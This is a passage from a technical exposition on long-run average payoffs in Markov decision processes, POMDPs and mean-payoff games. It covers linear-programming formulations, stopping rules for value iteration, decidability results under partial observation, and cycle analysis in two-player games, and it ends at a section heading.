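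The last step is to connect the components by collapsing each one into a single state. The controller then has to maximise the probability of winning, and its best move depends only on its current state. It can therefore make one permanent choice for each component, either to stay and use the component's positional policy or to head for a chosen exit. This gives one positional policy for the whole process, whether the goal is a high expected payoff or a high probability of reaching λ1.

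Applying the single-component program to the whole machine wrongly gives an average of 1. None of the program's constraints depend on where the controller starts, so it puts all the frequency on the perfect machine. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) derives its program for ergodic chains, which have only one recurrent class, so the problem doesn't arise there.

With several components, the standard program for the best expected payoff adds variables y(s, a) ≥ 0 for what happens before the play settles. Let α(s′) be the probability of starting in s′. The objective and the balance conditions stay the same, and every state s′ gets a further constraint:

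Σ x(s′, a) + Σ y(s′, a) = α(s′) + Σ P(s′|s, a) y(s, a).

The first two sums run over the actions at s′, and the last over all states and actions. The value of x at s′ measures the chance of settling there, and y describes the controller's movements before it settles. If the machine starts in up, the solution has y(up, overhaul) = 1, x(perfect, run) = 0.95, x(wreck, wait) = 0.05 and all other variables equal to 0. The objective is 0.95, as expected. Adding up the new constraints shows that the x variables sum to 1, so the program needs no separate equation for their total.

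### Value iteration and when to stop

Value iteration computes the best expected total reward over longer and longer horizons. Let tₙ(s) be the best total over n steps from state s, with t₀(s) = 0. Then

tₙ(s) = max over actions a of {r(s, a) + Σ P(s′|s, a) tₙ₋₁(s′)}.

Dividing tₙ by n gives an estimate that always converges to the best expected average, but slowly. The increase from tₙ₋₁ to tₙ is often a much better estimate. For the working machine without the overhaul, the first updates are:

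| n | tₙ(up) | tₙ(down) | increase at up | increase at down | tₙ(up)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2.81 | 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.937 |
| 4 | 3.719 | 2.81 | 0.909 | 0.91 | 0.930 |

The smallest and largest increases bound the best average. Raising the totals never lowers the result of an update, and adding u to every total adds u to the result. So if one update raises every total by at most u, every later update does too, and the long-run average is at most u. The same reasoning gives the lower bound. After four updates, the best average lies between 0.909 and 0.910. Ashok and colleagues recall the resulting rule from Puterman, which stops the updates in a communicating MDP when the largest and smallest increases differ by less than ε. Every increase is then within ε of the best average.

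Periodicity can prevent this rule from ever taking effect. Suppose running always broke the machine and going slow were impossible. The machine would alternate between up and down, with an average payoff of 1/2. The increases at up and down would be 1 and 0, then 0 and 1, and so on, so they would always differ by 1.

The usual fix adds a self-loop to every state. In one version, each action earns its usual reward, and the process then stays in the same state with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves as before. This leaves the long-run frequencies of a recurrent class unchanged, because x = ½x + ½xP has the same solutions as x = xP, where x is the vector of frequencies and P is the transition matrix. In the example, both increases are 1/2 at the second update, so the algorithm stops with the exact answer. The self-loops may slow convergence in other cases.

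Deciding when to stop the algorithm is harder with several end components. With the overhaul available, the increase at perfect is always 1 and at wreck always 0, so the rule for communicating MDPs never stops the algorithm. Puterman conjectured that the algorithm could stop once the difference between the largest and smallest increases no longer changed. Ashok and colleagues refute this conjecture and their own variant, which waits until the increase at each state no longer changes.

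The machine shows how the variant rule can stop too early. Over a short horizon, the overhaul isn't worth the lost step and the risk, so the increase at up settles near 0.909 within a few updates. With a tolerance of 0.001, the rule would stop at the sixth update. But the overhaul becomes worthwhile at the 26th update, and from the 27th on the increase is 0.95. The conjectured rules can fail even in a communicating MDP, and Ashok and colleagues' counterexample has only two states.

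Their sound method works on one maximal end component at a time. It makes each component aperiodic if necessary and runs value iteration until the bounds are close enough. It then collapses the components, adds the "stay" actions and uses an algorithm that also has guaranteed error bounds to compute the highest probability of winning. They prove that the result is within ε of the best expected payoff in every finite MDP.

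A second version simulates plays, keeps lower and upper bounds, and refines a component only when its value could affect the answer. For example, if rewards go up to 20 and the controller can reach a component with probability at most 0.001, that component contributes at most 0.02 to the expected payoff, so a user who needs a precision of 0.1 can ignore it. The user can stop this version at any time and still have valid bounds. In the experiments, Ashok and colleagues' methods were much faster on nearly every model than MultiGain, a tool based on linear programming.

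Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023) report in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* that without sound stopping rules, even the most widely used verification tools could return arbitrarily wrong results. They extend such rules from MDPs to games with long-run average objectives.

Even precise bounds may not show whether a threshold requirement is met. For λ1 = 0.9, four updates are enough to show that the working machine passes. For λ1 = 10/11, the lower bound approaches the threshold but never reaches it, so no number of updates can confirm that the machine meets the requirement of at least 10/11. Confirming this requires an exact method, such as policy iteration or linear programming with exact fractions.

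### Running times and the linear-programming result of 2026

| Task | Method | Time in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| payoff 1 almost surely | deletions on the graph | proportional to n × m |
| exact best average | policy iteration | exponential |
| exact best average | linear programming | polynomial |
| best average within ε | value iteration | may need exponentially many updates |

Until recently, the known polynomial-time algorithms for general linear programs were only weakly polynomial, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. This means that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. If an engineer changed a breakdown probability from 0.1 to 0.1000000001, the bound on the number of operations would go up, even though the machine would have no more states or actions.

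A strongly polynomial algorithm has no such dependence. The number of arithmetic operations and comparisons it uses is at most polynomial in the count of numbers in the input, however long those numbers are (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*). The numbers it computes along the way must also stay polynomial in length. Dadush and colleagues still listed the general case of linear programming as open on 20 October 2026. Part of the difficulty is that path-following interior-point methods, which approach the optimum through the inside of the feasible region, can't be strongly polynomial on all linear programs.

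On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The frequency program for an average-reward MDP has one variable per state–action pair and one balance equation per state, and its coefficients come directly from the rewards and transition probabilities. The algorithm therefore finds the best average in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone. Maximising the probability of reaching a good component is also a linear program, so the same bound covers the whole threshold procedure, including the comparisons with λ1 and λ2. Strongly polynomial algorithms already existed for special cases, such as deterministic average-reward MDPs, for which Zhong and Ye cite Karp's 1978 method.

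The result doesn't make Howard's policy iteration faster, because the exponential lower bounds apply to that particular algorithm. OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, rules out a polynomial simplex method that moves only from corner to corner, because on some feasible regions even the shortest route between two corners is too long. It doesn't show that policy iteration must be slow, because positional policies don't have this obstacle. With n states, changing the action at one state at a time turns any positional policy into an optimal one in at most n changes, though it is hard to know which changes to make.

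Linear programming's better worst-case bound does not make it the best choice for large models. *Efficient Strategy Iteration for Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* reports that solvers often run out of time or memory while still building the program. The paper instead speeds up policy iteration by splitting the process into components and solving smaller systems of equations, or by evaluating policies only approximately when that is enough to find an improvement. On many models, this made policy iteration orders of magnitude faster and comparable in speed to value iteration.

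## Partial observation: where the threshold decides what can be computed

If the controller sees the state, an algorithm can check either payoff constraint in polynomial time. If it sees only signals, the choice of threshold can decide whether a correct algorithm exists at all. Chatterjee and Chmelík found where the line runs:

| Requirement on a POMDP | Finite-memory policies | All policies |
|---|---|---|
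| payoff 1 almost surely | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| payoff above λ1 almost surely | undecidable | undecidable |
| either payoff constraint, with a probability threshold below 1 | undecidable | undecidable |

In each case the question is whether some policy meets the requirement. "Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every POMDP, though particular POMDPs may be easy. "EXPTIME-complete" means that an algorithm can answer it in exponential time, and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable in exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists.

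### Beliefs and belief supports

Suppose the owner of the original breakdown machine, without the overhaul, gets no signal about whether it is up or down. Every action is now possible in both states. Repairing a working machine wastes a step, and running a broken one, fast or slow, earns 0 and leaves it broken.

The controller's belief is the probability it assigns to each state, given everything it has done and observed. After k runs in a row, a machine that was up at the start is still up with probability 0.9ᵏ. If the owner runs the machine k times, repairs it and repeats, the average reward is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ)/(k + 1), which peaks at about 0.688 when k = 4. Going slow forever earns 0.8, so being unable to observe the machine's state lowers the owner's best average from 10/11 to 0.8.

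A belief is awkward to compute with because it can take infinitely many values, but its support, the set of states with positive probability, can take only finitely many. The blind owner's belief support is {up} after a repair and {up, down} after any number of runs.

Belief supports are not enough memory for payoff 1, even though the recurrent-class test ignores exact probabilities. They are enough for reaching a target state almost surely, as Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues note in *Revelations* (2024).

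### Seven states and one useful trick

Chatterjee and Chmelík's counterexample has a start state and six others. From the start, either action leads to each of the six with probability 1/6. All six give the same signal, so from then on the controller learns nothing:

| State | Reward | After a | After b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | X′ | Y |
| X′ | 1 | Y′ | X |
| Z | 1 | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | 1 | Z | Y′ |
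| Y | 0 | X or Z, equally likely | X or Z, equally likely |
| Y′ | 0 | X′ or Z′, equally likely | X′ or Z′, equally likely |

Under either action, a or b, each of the six states can be reached in one step from at least one of the six. After the first step, the belief support is therefore always the whole set, whatever the controller does. A policy that depends only on the belief support must then act the same way at every later step, so it can always play a, always play b, or randomize with fixed probabilities. In each case the play keeps returning to Y and Y′. The balance equations give an average payoff of 3/5 for always playing a and for always playing b. The best mixture plays each action with probability 1/2 and averages 2/3.

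Alternating between a and b gets payoff 1. If the play is in X when the next action is a, then a moves it to X′, b moves it back to X, and the reward is 1 at every step from then on. Z and Z′ form a similar loop, with b played in Z and a in Z′.

A play that is out of step soon gets back in step. From X with b due, it moves to Y and then to X or Z, again with b due. If it reaches Z, it has joined the good loop, and if it returns to X, the process repeats. Each try includes one step with reward 0 and succeeds with probability 1/2, so the play is still out of step after k tries with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The steps with reward 0 therefore almost surely stop, although the controller can never detect when.

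The belief support doesn't show this progress. After many steps of alternating, nearly all the probability before an a is on X and Z′, but the other four states still have a tiny positive probability, so they stay in the support.

The failure occurs even when the controller can observe the rewards. In a second version of the example, the only state that earns 0 is an added one with its own signal, so the controller sees every loss. Strategies based on belief supports still fail there, and alternating still works.

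### Collapsing a large memory

A winning policy may therefore have to remember more than the belief support, and it isn't obvious that the memory it needs is bounded. Chatterjee and Chmelík prove that if some finite-memory policy has payoff 1 almost surely, then so does a policy with at most 2^(3|S|+|A|) memory states, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions.

The proof starts from any winning policy, however large its memory, and the finite Markov chain of state–memory pairs that it creates. The new policy's memory holds four records:

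- the current belief support;
- for each state, whether the old policy would win from that state with its current memory;
- for each state, whether the pair of that state and the current memory is recurrent in the chain;
- the set of actions that the old policy might play now.

Each of the first three records takes one bit per state and the last takes one bit per action, which gives the bound. The new policy treats two old memory states as the same if their records agree. It picks an action at random from the recorded ones, then picks its next records at random from those the old policy could have produced.

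Merging memory states could in principle create new ways to lose. The proof rules this out in three steps:

1. Marks persist. Every successor of a winning pair is winning, and every successor of a recurrent pair is recurrent. A play under the new policy therefore never loses a mark it has gained, and it carries the "winning" mark from the start.
2. The new policy can follow any path that the old one could. It always has some chance of reaching a state marked recurrent, and since its chain is finite, it almost surely reaches one.
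3. In a state marked both winning and recurrent, the recurrent-class test implies that every recorded action earns 1. Both marks persist, so every later step earns 1 too.

For the alternating policy, the records mark X and Z′ as recurrent when a is due, and X′ and Z when b is due. The belief support lacks this information. With seven states and two actions, the general bound allows 2²³ memory states (about 8.4 million), but the alternating policy needs only two.

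### From payoff 1 to reaching a target

The bound makes the problem decidable, because an algorithm can try every policy up to that size. This would take doubly exponential time. Chatterjee and Chmelík save one exponential by building a larger POMDP in which the controller writes its own records as it goes along:

1. At the start, the controller chooses records that mark the start state as winning.
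2. It then plays one of the recorded actions. The action is legal only if it earns 1 in every state of the belief support that has both marks.
3. After the signal, it chooses new records with the updated belief support. They are legal only if every mark carries over to all possible successors.
4. An illegal choice leads to a trap that earns 0 forever.

The controller's goal is now to reach a state with both marks while never risking the trap. After that, every legal choice earns 1.

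The controller gains nothing by marking the wrong state. Suppose it marks Z as recurrent and plays a. The play may then be in Y, so Y must inherit the mark. But both actions earn 0 in Y, so the controller has no legal action. If it marks X instead and plays a, X′ inherits the mark, and playing b passes it back to X. The controller can keep alternating a and b forever.

This leaves an almost-sure reachability problem, which the algorithm solves by deletions much like those for visible states. Here, though, an action survives only if it is safe in every state that the controller can't tell apart from the current one. The algorithm also deletes a whole group of indistinguishable states if any of them has no path to the target. It repeats these deletions until nothing changes, and the controller then chooses among the surviving actions with equal probability. The deletions take time quadratic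 in the size of the larger POMDP, so the total time is 2^O(|S|+|A|).

A much faster algorithm is impossible in the worst case, because the payoff-1 problem includes staying safe as a special case. If every safe state has reward 1 and every unsafe state is a permanent trap with reward 0, the payoff is almost surely 1 exactly when the play almost surely stays safe. Deciding whether a controller with partial observation can ensure this is EXPTIME-hard, which follows from a 1984 result of Reif on games with hidden information. Exponential memory is also sometimes necessary. The 2015 journal version of Chatterjee and Chmelík's paper adds a prototype implementation and tests it on several examples.

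### A threshold of 1/2 and probabilistic automata

No such bound exists for a threshold below 1. The proof uses probabilistic automata, which read a finite word letter by letter and move between finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter. An automaton accepts a word with the probability that it ends in one of its final states. Such an automaton is in effect a POMDP without signals that has letters as actions and stops after finitely many steps.

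For example, an automaton could have one letter, a, and two states. It starts in the first state, and each a moves it to the second with probability 0.3. Once in the second state, it stays there. If the second state is final, the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

It is undecidable whether an automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2, a classical result that Chatterjee and Chmelík take from Paz's 1971 textbook. The one-letter automaton is easy because longer words are always better. With several letters, a letter may help in one state and hurt in another. A search through longer and longer words will eventually find a suitable one if it exists, but there is no general rule for when to stop if it doesn't.

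Chatterjee and Chmelík turn this question into one about averages. Their POMDP gives no useful signals, and the controller plays it in rounds:

- Each letter takes two steps, which earn 1 and 0.
- At the end of the word, a test earns 1 if the automaton is in a final state and 0 otherwise.
- The automaton then returns to its initial state for the next round.

Any action out of turn leads to a permanent trap with reward 0. If the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability μ, a round with that word lasts 2n + 1 steps and earns n + μ on average. The average reward per step is

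(n + μ)/(2n + 1) = 1/2 + (μ − 1/2)/(2n + 1).

It is above 1/2 exactly when μ is. (In the formal construction, preparing the test takes two more steps, which earn 1 and 0. The average becomes (n + 1 + μ)/(2n + 3), which is above 1/2 in the same cases.)

| Word | μ | Steps per round | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 3 | 1.3/3, about 0.433 |
| aa | 0.51 | 5 | 2.51/5 = 0.502 |
| aaa | 0.657 | 7 | 3.657/7, about 0.522 |

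Suppose the controller plays aa in every round. Each round earns 3 with probability 0.51 and 2 with probability 0.49, independently of the other rounds. By the strong law of large numbers, the average reward per round almost surely converges to 2.51, so the average reward per step, measured at the ends of rounds, converges to 2.51/5 = 0.502. An unfinished round has at most four steps, so its effect on the running average tends to zero. The payoff is therefore almost surely 0.502.

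The convergence can be slow. After 10,000 rounds the expected total is 25,100 with a standard deviation of 50, so the 25,000 needed for an average of 1/2 is only two standard deviations below the expected total. After a million rounds, the total needed is twenty standard deviations below the expected total.

Conversely, suppose the automaton accepts no word with probability above 1/2. Without useful signals, a policy is just a fixed sequence of actions, possibly drawn at random beforehand. In any such sequence, each finished round earns on average at most half its length, and an unfinished round can earn at most half a unit more than half its length. The expected running average after m steps is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/(2m). By Fatou's lemma, the expected payoff is at most 1/2, so the payoff can't be almost surely above 1/2. This argument also covers policies with infinite memory, so both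 entries in that row of the first table are undecidable.

Undecidability also implies that there is no computable bound on the memory needed to exceed a threshold. An algorithm can list finite-memory policies and check each in turn, so it will eventually find a winning one if there is one. If a formula like 2^(3|S|+|A|) bounded the memory needed, the algorithm could stop after checking every policy within that bound, and the problem would be decidable.

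This construction needs a strict threshold because a controller that never tests gets exactly 1/2 and would trivially meet a requirement of "at least 1/2". The non-strict version needs a different argument, given in the next construction.

### Payoff 1 with unlimited memory

The value 1 problem is to decide whether an automaton accepts words with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues give a small example in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024). A blind controller can wait or commit. While it waits, a hidden state may change from "not ready" to "ready". Committing succeeds if the state is ready and fails permanently otherwise. If each wait makes the state ready with probability 1/2, then committing after k waits succeeds with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The controller can therefore succeed with probability arbitrarily close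 to 1, but never exactly 1.

If we treat this example as an automaton with the letter "wait" and the final state "ready", it has value 1 although it accepts no word with probability 1. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that the value 1 problem is undecidable. The problem of whether an automaton accepts some word with probability exactly 1 is decidable and PSPACE-complete.

In their second reduction, Chatterjee and Chmelík again let the controller play words in rounds without useful signals. Reading letters now earns 0. A test leads to a "good" state if the automaton is in a final state and to a "bad" state otherwise, but the controller never learns which one it reached. It can stay there for as long as it chooses, earning 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and then start again.

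Suppose the automaton has value 1. In round i, the controller plays a word that the automaton accepts with probability at least 1 − 2^−(i+1). In the waiting example, i + 1 waits are enough. The controller then stays for at least i − 1 times the combined number of steps before the stay and in the next word and test.

The probabilities of landing in bad are at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and their sum is at most 1/2. Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that almost surely only finitely many stays are in bad, so every stay from some round on is in good. Even if everything else had earned 0, the running average would be at least 1 − 1/i from the end of such a stay until the next one begins. The next stay raises the average again, so the payoff is almost surely 1.

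In a failed round, the controller may spend millions of steps in bad, which pulls the running average towards 0, but its later stays in good are long enough to offset this.

Now suppose the automaton doesn't have value 1. Then for some c > 0 it accepts every word with probability at most 1 − c. At any step, the play is in good with at most that probability, so the expected running average never exceeds 1 − c. The expected payoff is also at most 1 − c, by Fatou's lemma. A policy that achieved payoff 1 almost surely would have expected payoff 1, so no such policy exists.

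For the same POMDP, the question is easier if the controller has finite memory. Losses must eventually stop, so the controller must at some point make a last test and then stay in good forever. That test must succeed with certainty, so the automaton must accept some word with probability exactly 1. The waiting example has no such word, so only policies with infinite memory get payoff 1. If the controller could see the state, it would wait until the state was ready, and a positional policy would be enough.

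A probability threshold below 1 makes even the finite-memory problem undecidable. If the controller tests once and then stays forever, its payoff is 1 with probability μ, where μ is the probability that the automaton accepts the word the controller chose. Asking for payoff 1 with probability at least 0.6 is therefore the same as asking for a word that the automaton accepts with probability at least 0.6.

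The construction also shows that the non-strict threshold problem is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed that no algorithm can always tell whether an automaton accepts some word with probability at least 0.99 or accepts every word with probability at most 0.01, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. In the first case, the controller can repeat the good word with long stays of equal length, which gives a payoff close to 0.99 almost surely. In the second, every policy has an expected payoff of at most 0.01. An algorithm that decided whether some policy achieves a payoff of at least 1/2 almost surely could tell the cases apart, as could one that estimated the best expected average to within 0.4, so neither can exist.

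### Finite memory for the expected average

Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019), in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives*, prove that for every POMDP and every ε > 0, some finite-memory policy comes within ε of the best expected average. In the waiting example, only a payoff of exactly 1 needs infinite memory. A controller that waits ten times in each round and then stays for a long, fixed time has a payoff close to 0.999.

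Chatterjee and colleagues build their proof on the pathwise uniform value of Venel and Ziliotto, whose controller steers towards a belief from which the running averages almost surely converge. The limit depends only on the hidden state at that point. They group the hidden states by this limit and, for each group, track the set of states the play may have reached since.

This gives a list of belief supports, one for each group, and only finitely many such lists exist. The controller can therefore divide time into long blocks and choose its actions for each block based only on the current list. As with payoff 1, a finite record built from several belief supports is enough, although a single belief support is not.

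If the controller is blind, it can repeat a cycle of actions after some initial phase. In general POMDPs, there may be no k for which remembering only the last k steps is enough, so the controller has to choose what to remember.

Approximating the value remains undecidable, but an algorithm can now compute lower bounds that rise towards it, by going through all finite-memory policies and computing the expected average of each. If the value is above a number x, the algorithm will eventually confirm this. There is no general way to compute upper bounds that fall towards the value, so we can't tell how close a lower bound is.

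Logical goals, such as "repair every breakdown", are harder to handle here than limit averages. In a parity objective, a standard form for these goals, each state has a number, and the outcome depends on the highest (or, in some papers, the lowest) number that keeps recurring. Chatterjee and colleagues point to blind processes where an infinite-memory policy meets a parity objective with probability 1 while every finite-memory policy meets it with probability 0. When states are visible, limit averages are usually harder than parity objectives.

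### Processes that forget, and signals that reveal

Several recent papers look for classes of POMDPs where algorithms do exist. One idea is to require that the past stops mattering. Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024), in *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, study blind controllers of processes that forget their starting point. For every ε, there must be a length n₀ such that after any n₀ or more actions, the probabilities of the current states differ by at most ε between any two starting states. (The difference is half the sum of the absolute differences.)

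The blind owner's machine fails this condition because a machine that always goes slow stays up if it started up and down if it started down. Now suppose that after every step there is a 1% chance that someone replaces the machine with a new one, whatever its state. Each step then multiplies the difference by at most 0.99, so it is below 0.01 after 459 steps.

A finite MDP can then approximate the infinite set of beliefs. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that approximating the best long-run average is decidable for this class. Whether that average is strictly above a given number remains undecidable. Even when the process forgets its past, the average can be too close to the threshold for an approximation to settle the question.

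Another idea is to require signals that sometimes reveal the state. Belly and colleagues define two versions:

- A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the controller almost surely knows the exact state infinitely often.
- It is strongly revealing if every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

Their results cover only logical goals. In strongly revealing POMDPs, if some policy meets a parity objective almost surely, then so does a policy that depends only on the belief support, and deciding whether one exists is EXPTIME-complete. Weakly revealing POMDPs are harder because the state may stay hidden for any length of time between revelations. In one of their examples, the controller has to play an action more and more times in a row to become more and more certain before it takes a risk, as in the waiting example. Almost-sure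 parity is decidable in weakly revealing POMDPs if the numbers on the states are 0, 1 and 2, but undecidable if they are 1, 2 and 3.

The tiger problem, a standard test case, illustrates the strong version. A controller must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Each time it listens, it gets a right hint with probability 80%, a wrong hint with probability 15%, and a sound that reveals which door hides the tiger with probability 5%. Hints alone would never make the controller completely sure, but it can keep listening until it hears the revealing sound, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then open the right door.

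Part of this carries over to payoff 1. With finite memory, payoff 1 means that losses almost surely stop, and avoiding a given set of states from some time on is a parity objective. Belief supports are therefore enough memory for this requirement in a strongly revealing POMDP. In the seven-state example, a signal that occasionally revealed the state would let the controller synchronize with the process deliberately. With infinite memory, payoff 1 is no longer equivalent to the parity objective, because losses may become rare without stopping.

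*Revealing POMDPs*, by Asadi and colleagues, extends the results on strongly revealing POMDPs, again for logical goals only. If a controller can meet a parity objective with probability arbitrarily close to 1, it can also meet it with probability 1, so the waiting example has no counterpart here. An algorithm can approximate the best probability in exponential time.

Limit averages followed in September 2026. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie prove in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* that approximating the best expected average in strongly revealing POMDPs is EXPTIME-complete. Their algorithm resembles the one for visible states that collapses end components:

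1. Build a finite MDP whose states are the belief supports, and split it into maximal end components.
2. Approximate the best average within each component by the best average over a long finite horizon.
3. Whenever a signal reveals the state, let the controller commit to staying in a component that contains it. The controller then wins with probability equal to that component's best average.
4. Approximate the highest probability of winning.

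Step 2 works only if the best average in a component doesn't depend on the exact belief. To prove this, Asadi and colleagues compare two copies of the process with different initial beliefs. The first follows a good policy until a signal reveals its state. The second waits until a signal reveals its state too, then steers to the state revealed in the first copy, which it can do because both are in the same component. From there it imitates the first copy and earns the same rewards after a delay, which doesn't affect the long-run average.

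The lower bound holds even for rough estimates. Asadi and colleagues reduce the problem of staying safe to revealing POMDPs whose value is either 0 or 1, so estimating the value to within any fixed error below 1/2 is as hard as computing it exactly.

In one application, the machine has a sensor that reports its exact state with probability 1/2 after each step and otherwise reports nothing. The owner can run the machine until the sensor reports a breakdown, then repair it. On average, a cycle has ten productive runs, one wasted run before the report arrives and one repair, so the average payoff is 10/12, or about 0.833, compared with 0.8 from going slow. If the sensor works with probability p, the average is 10/(10 + 1/p), so this plan is better than going slow only if p is above 0.4.

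| Work | Processes covered | Limit averages or logical goals |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterjee and Chmelík | all POMDPs | limit averages, payoff of each play |
| Chatterjee and colleagues (2019) | all POMDPs | limit averages, expected |
| Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) | blind controllers, processes that forget | limit averages, expected |
| Asadi and colleagues (2024) | all POMDPs, with a fixed amount of memory | logical: reaching a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 |
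| Belly and colleagues | weakly and strongly revealing POMDPs | logical |
| Asadi and colleagues (2025) | strongly revealing POMDPs | logical |
| Asadi and colleagues (2026) | strongly revealing POMDPs | limit averages, expected |

The algorithm for revealing POMDPs is also useful for POMDPs that reveal nothing. Belly and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of a revealing signal to every transition. A controller can ignore the extra signals, so if no policy meets a requirement with them, none meets it without them. For the same reason, the best expected average with the extra signals is an upper bound on the original one, and an algorithm can approximate this bound. Together with lower bounds from finite-memory policies, this bound sometimes determines the original value. For the blind owner's machine, a 10% chance of a report after each step is too small to make running worthwhile,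 so the upper bound is 0.8, which going slow achieves.

The two bounds can also stay far apart, as with the hidden switch whose setting the controller had to guess. Without signals, the best expected average is 1/2. Any positive chance of a revealing signal raises the upper bound to 1, because the controller can wait for the signal and guess correctly from then on.

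## Playing against an opponent

In every process so far, chance decided whatever the controller didn't. A mean-payoff game replaces chance with an opponent who wants the long-run average to be as low as possible. This suits a designer who needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on transition probabilities. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, name two uses: building a controller that must cope with anything its environment does, and planning against an adversary.

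### Comparing cycles

The players, Max and Min, move a token around a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one of them and has at least one outgoing edge, and each edge carries a reward. The owner of the token's current vertex chooses the next edge. Max wants a high limit-average payoff and Min a low one, and both see every move. Here is a game with four vertices:

| Vertex | Owner | Possible moves and their rewards |
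|---|---|---|
| A | Max | to B for 1, or to C for 0.5 |
| B | Min | to A for 0.5, or to D for 0.9 |
| C | Max | to A for 0.9 |
| D | Min | to A for 0 |

If both players use positional policies, the token ends up going round a single cycle forever, and the payoff is the average reward on that cycle. Only A and B offer a choice, so there are four cases:

| | Min moves from B to A | Min moves from B to D |
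|---|---|---|
| Max moves from A to B | 1.5/2 = 0.75 | 1.9/3, about 0.633 |
| Max moves from A to C | 1.4/2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

Max can guarantee 0.7 by always moving to C, whereas moving to B guarantees only 0.633. Min can hold Max to 0.7 by always moving from B to D. The two guarantees agree, so the value of the game is 0.7. Both players have to pass up the option that is better immediately. Max gives up a reward of 1 at A, and Min concedes 0.9 instead of 0.5 at B because Max's reward on the next move is then 0.

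The table leaves out policies with memory, but they can't help either player. Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved in 1979 that both players always have positional policies that are optimal against every policy of the other. Liggett and Lippman had shown the same in 1969 for games that also have chance vertices, where the next edge is chosen at random with fixed probabilities.

For the four-vertex game, gains and biases confirm this. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, give the equations for games, which take a maximum at Max's vertices and a minimum at Min's. When every vertex has the same gain g, they reduce to

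b(v) = max or min over the moves from v to w of {r(v, w) − g + b(w)}.

With g = 0.7, a solution is b(A) = 0, b(B) = −0.5, b(C) = 0.2 and b(D) = −0.7. If Max always moves from A to C, then every move from v to w earns at least 0.7 + b(v) − b(w). Over n steps, all the biases cancel except those of the first and last vertices, which differ by at most 0.9, so the average after n steps is at least 0.7 − 0.9/n, whatever Min does. If Min always moves from B to D, the same calculation shows that the average is at most 0.7 + 0.9/n, whatever Max does.

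Because these bounds hold at every time step, Max guarantees a liminf of at least 0.7 and Min guarantees a limsup of at most 0.7, so the value is 0.7 under both definitions. The same argument works in any mean-payoff game with n vertices. Once Max commits to an optimal positional policy, every cycle Min can still reach averages at least the value, and any finite stretch of play consists of such cycles plus fewer than n leftover steps. If both players play suboptimally, the running averages can still oscillate forever, but neither player can force a gain from the oscillation. If the game has chance vertices, a player facing a fixed positional policy is in effect controlling an MDP, where the optimal values under liminf and limsup are equal.

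### Forcing payoff 1

Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and Max can force a payoff of 1. Then some positional policy forces it. Under that policy, every cycle the token can reach must average 1, because otherwise Min could repeat a cycle with a lower average forever. Since no reward exceeds 1, every edge on those cycles earns exactly 1. Any reachable edge that earns less lies on no cycle, so once the token crosses it, the token can never return to the vertex it left. In a graph with n vertices, a play can cross such edges at most n − 1 times. So Max can force a payoff of 1 exactly when Max can force a play that eventually earns only 1s, and Max can do so with at most n − 1 rewards below 1.

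An algorithm can find the vertices from which this is possible without any arithmetic:

1. Delete every edge that earns less than 1.
2. Delete each of Max's vertices that has no edge left, and each of Min's vertices that has lost any edge. Delete the edges into deleted vertices, and repeat until nothing changes. From the surviving vertices, Max can earn 1 at every step.
3. Mark the survivors as won, together with every vertex from which Max can force the token to reach a won vertex.
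4. Restore the graph and repeat the steps, but now keep every edge into a won vertex, whatever it earns, and never delete a won vertex. Stop when a round adds no new won vertices.

If the rewards in the four-vertex game are changed so that every move earns 1 except the one from D to A, which still earns 0, then deleting that edge removes D, and then B, because Min can move from B to D. A and C remain. The token always reaches A from B and D, so Max can force payoff 1 from all four vertices. If Max always moved from A to B, Min could hold the payoff to 2/3.

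Step 4 matters for a vertex where Min can either stay for a reward of 1 or move to a won vertex for a reward of 0. The first round rejects this vertex because Min can cause a loss there and can also stay. But Max gets payoff 1 either way, and the second round accepts the vertex. The algorithm runs at most n rounds, and each takes time proportional to the number of edges m, so the total time is at most proportional to n × m.

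With a lower threshold, the size of every reward can matter. In the original game, Max can't force an average of 0.72. If the reward for moving from D to A is raised from 0 to 0.3, the cycle through A, B and D averages 2.2/3, about 0.733, so Max can force 0.72 by moving from A to B. This becomes the best move at A when the reward passes 0.2, and finding that value requires comparing averages.

### The threshold problem before 2026

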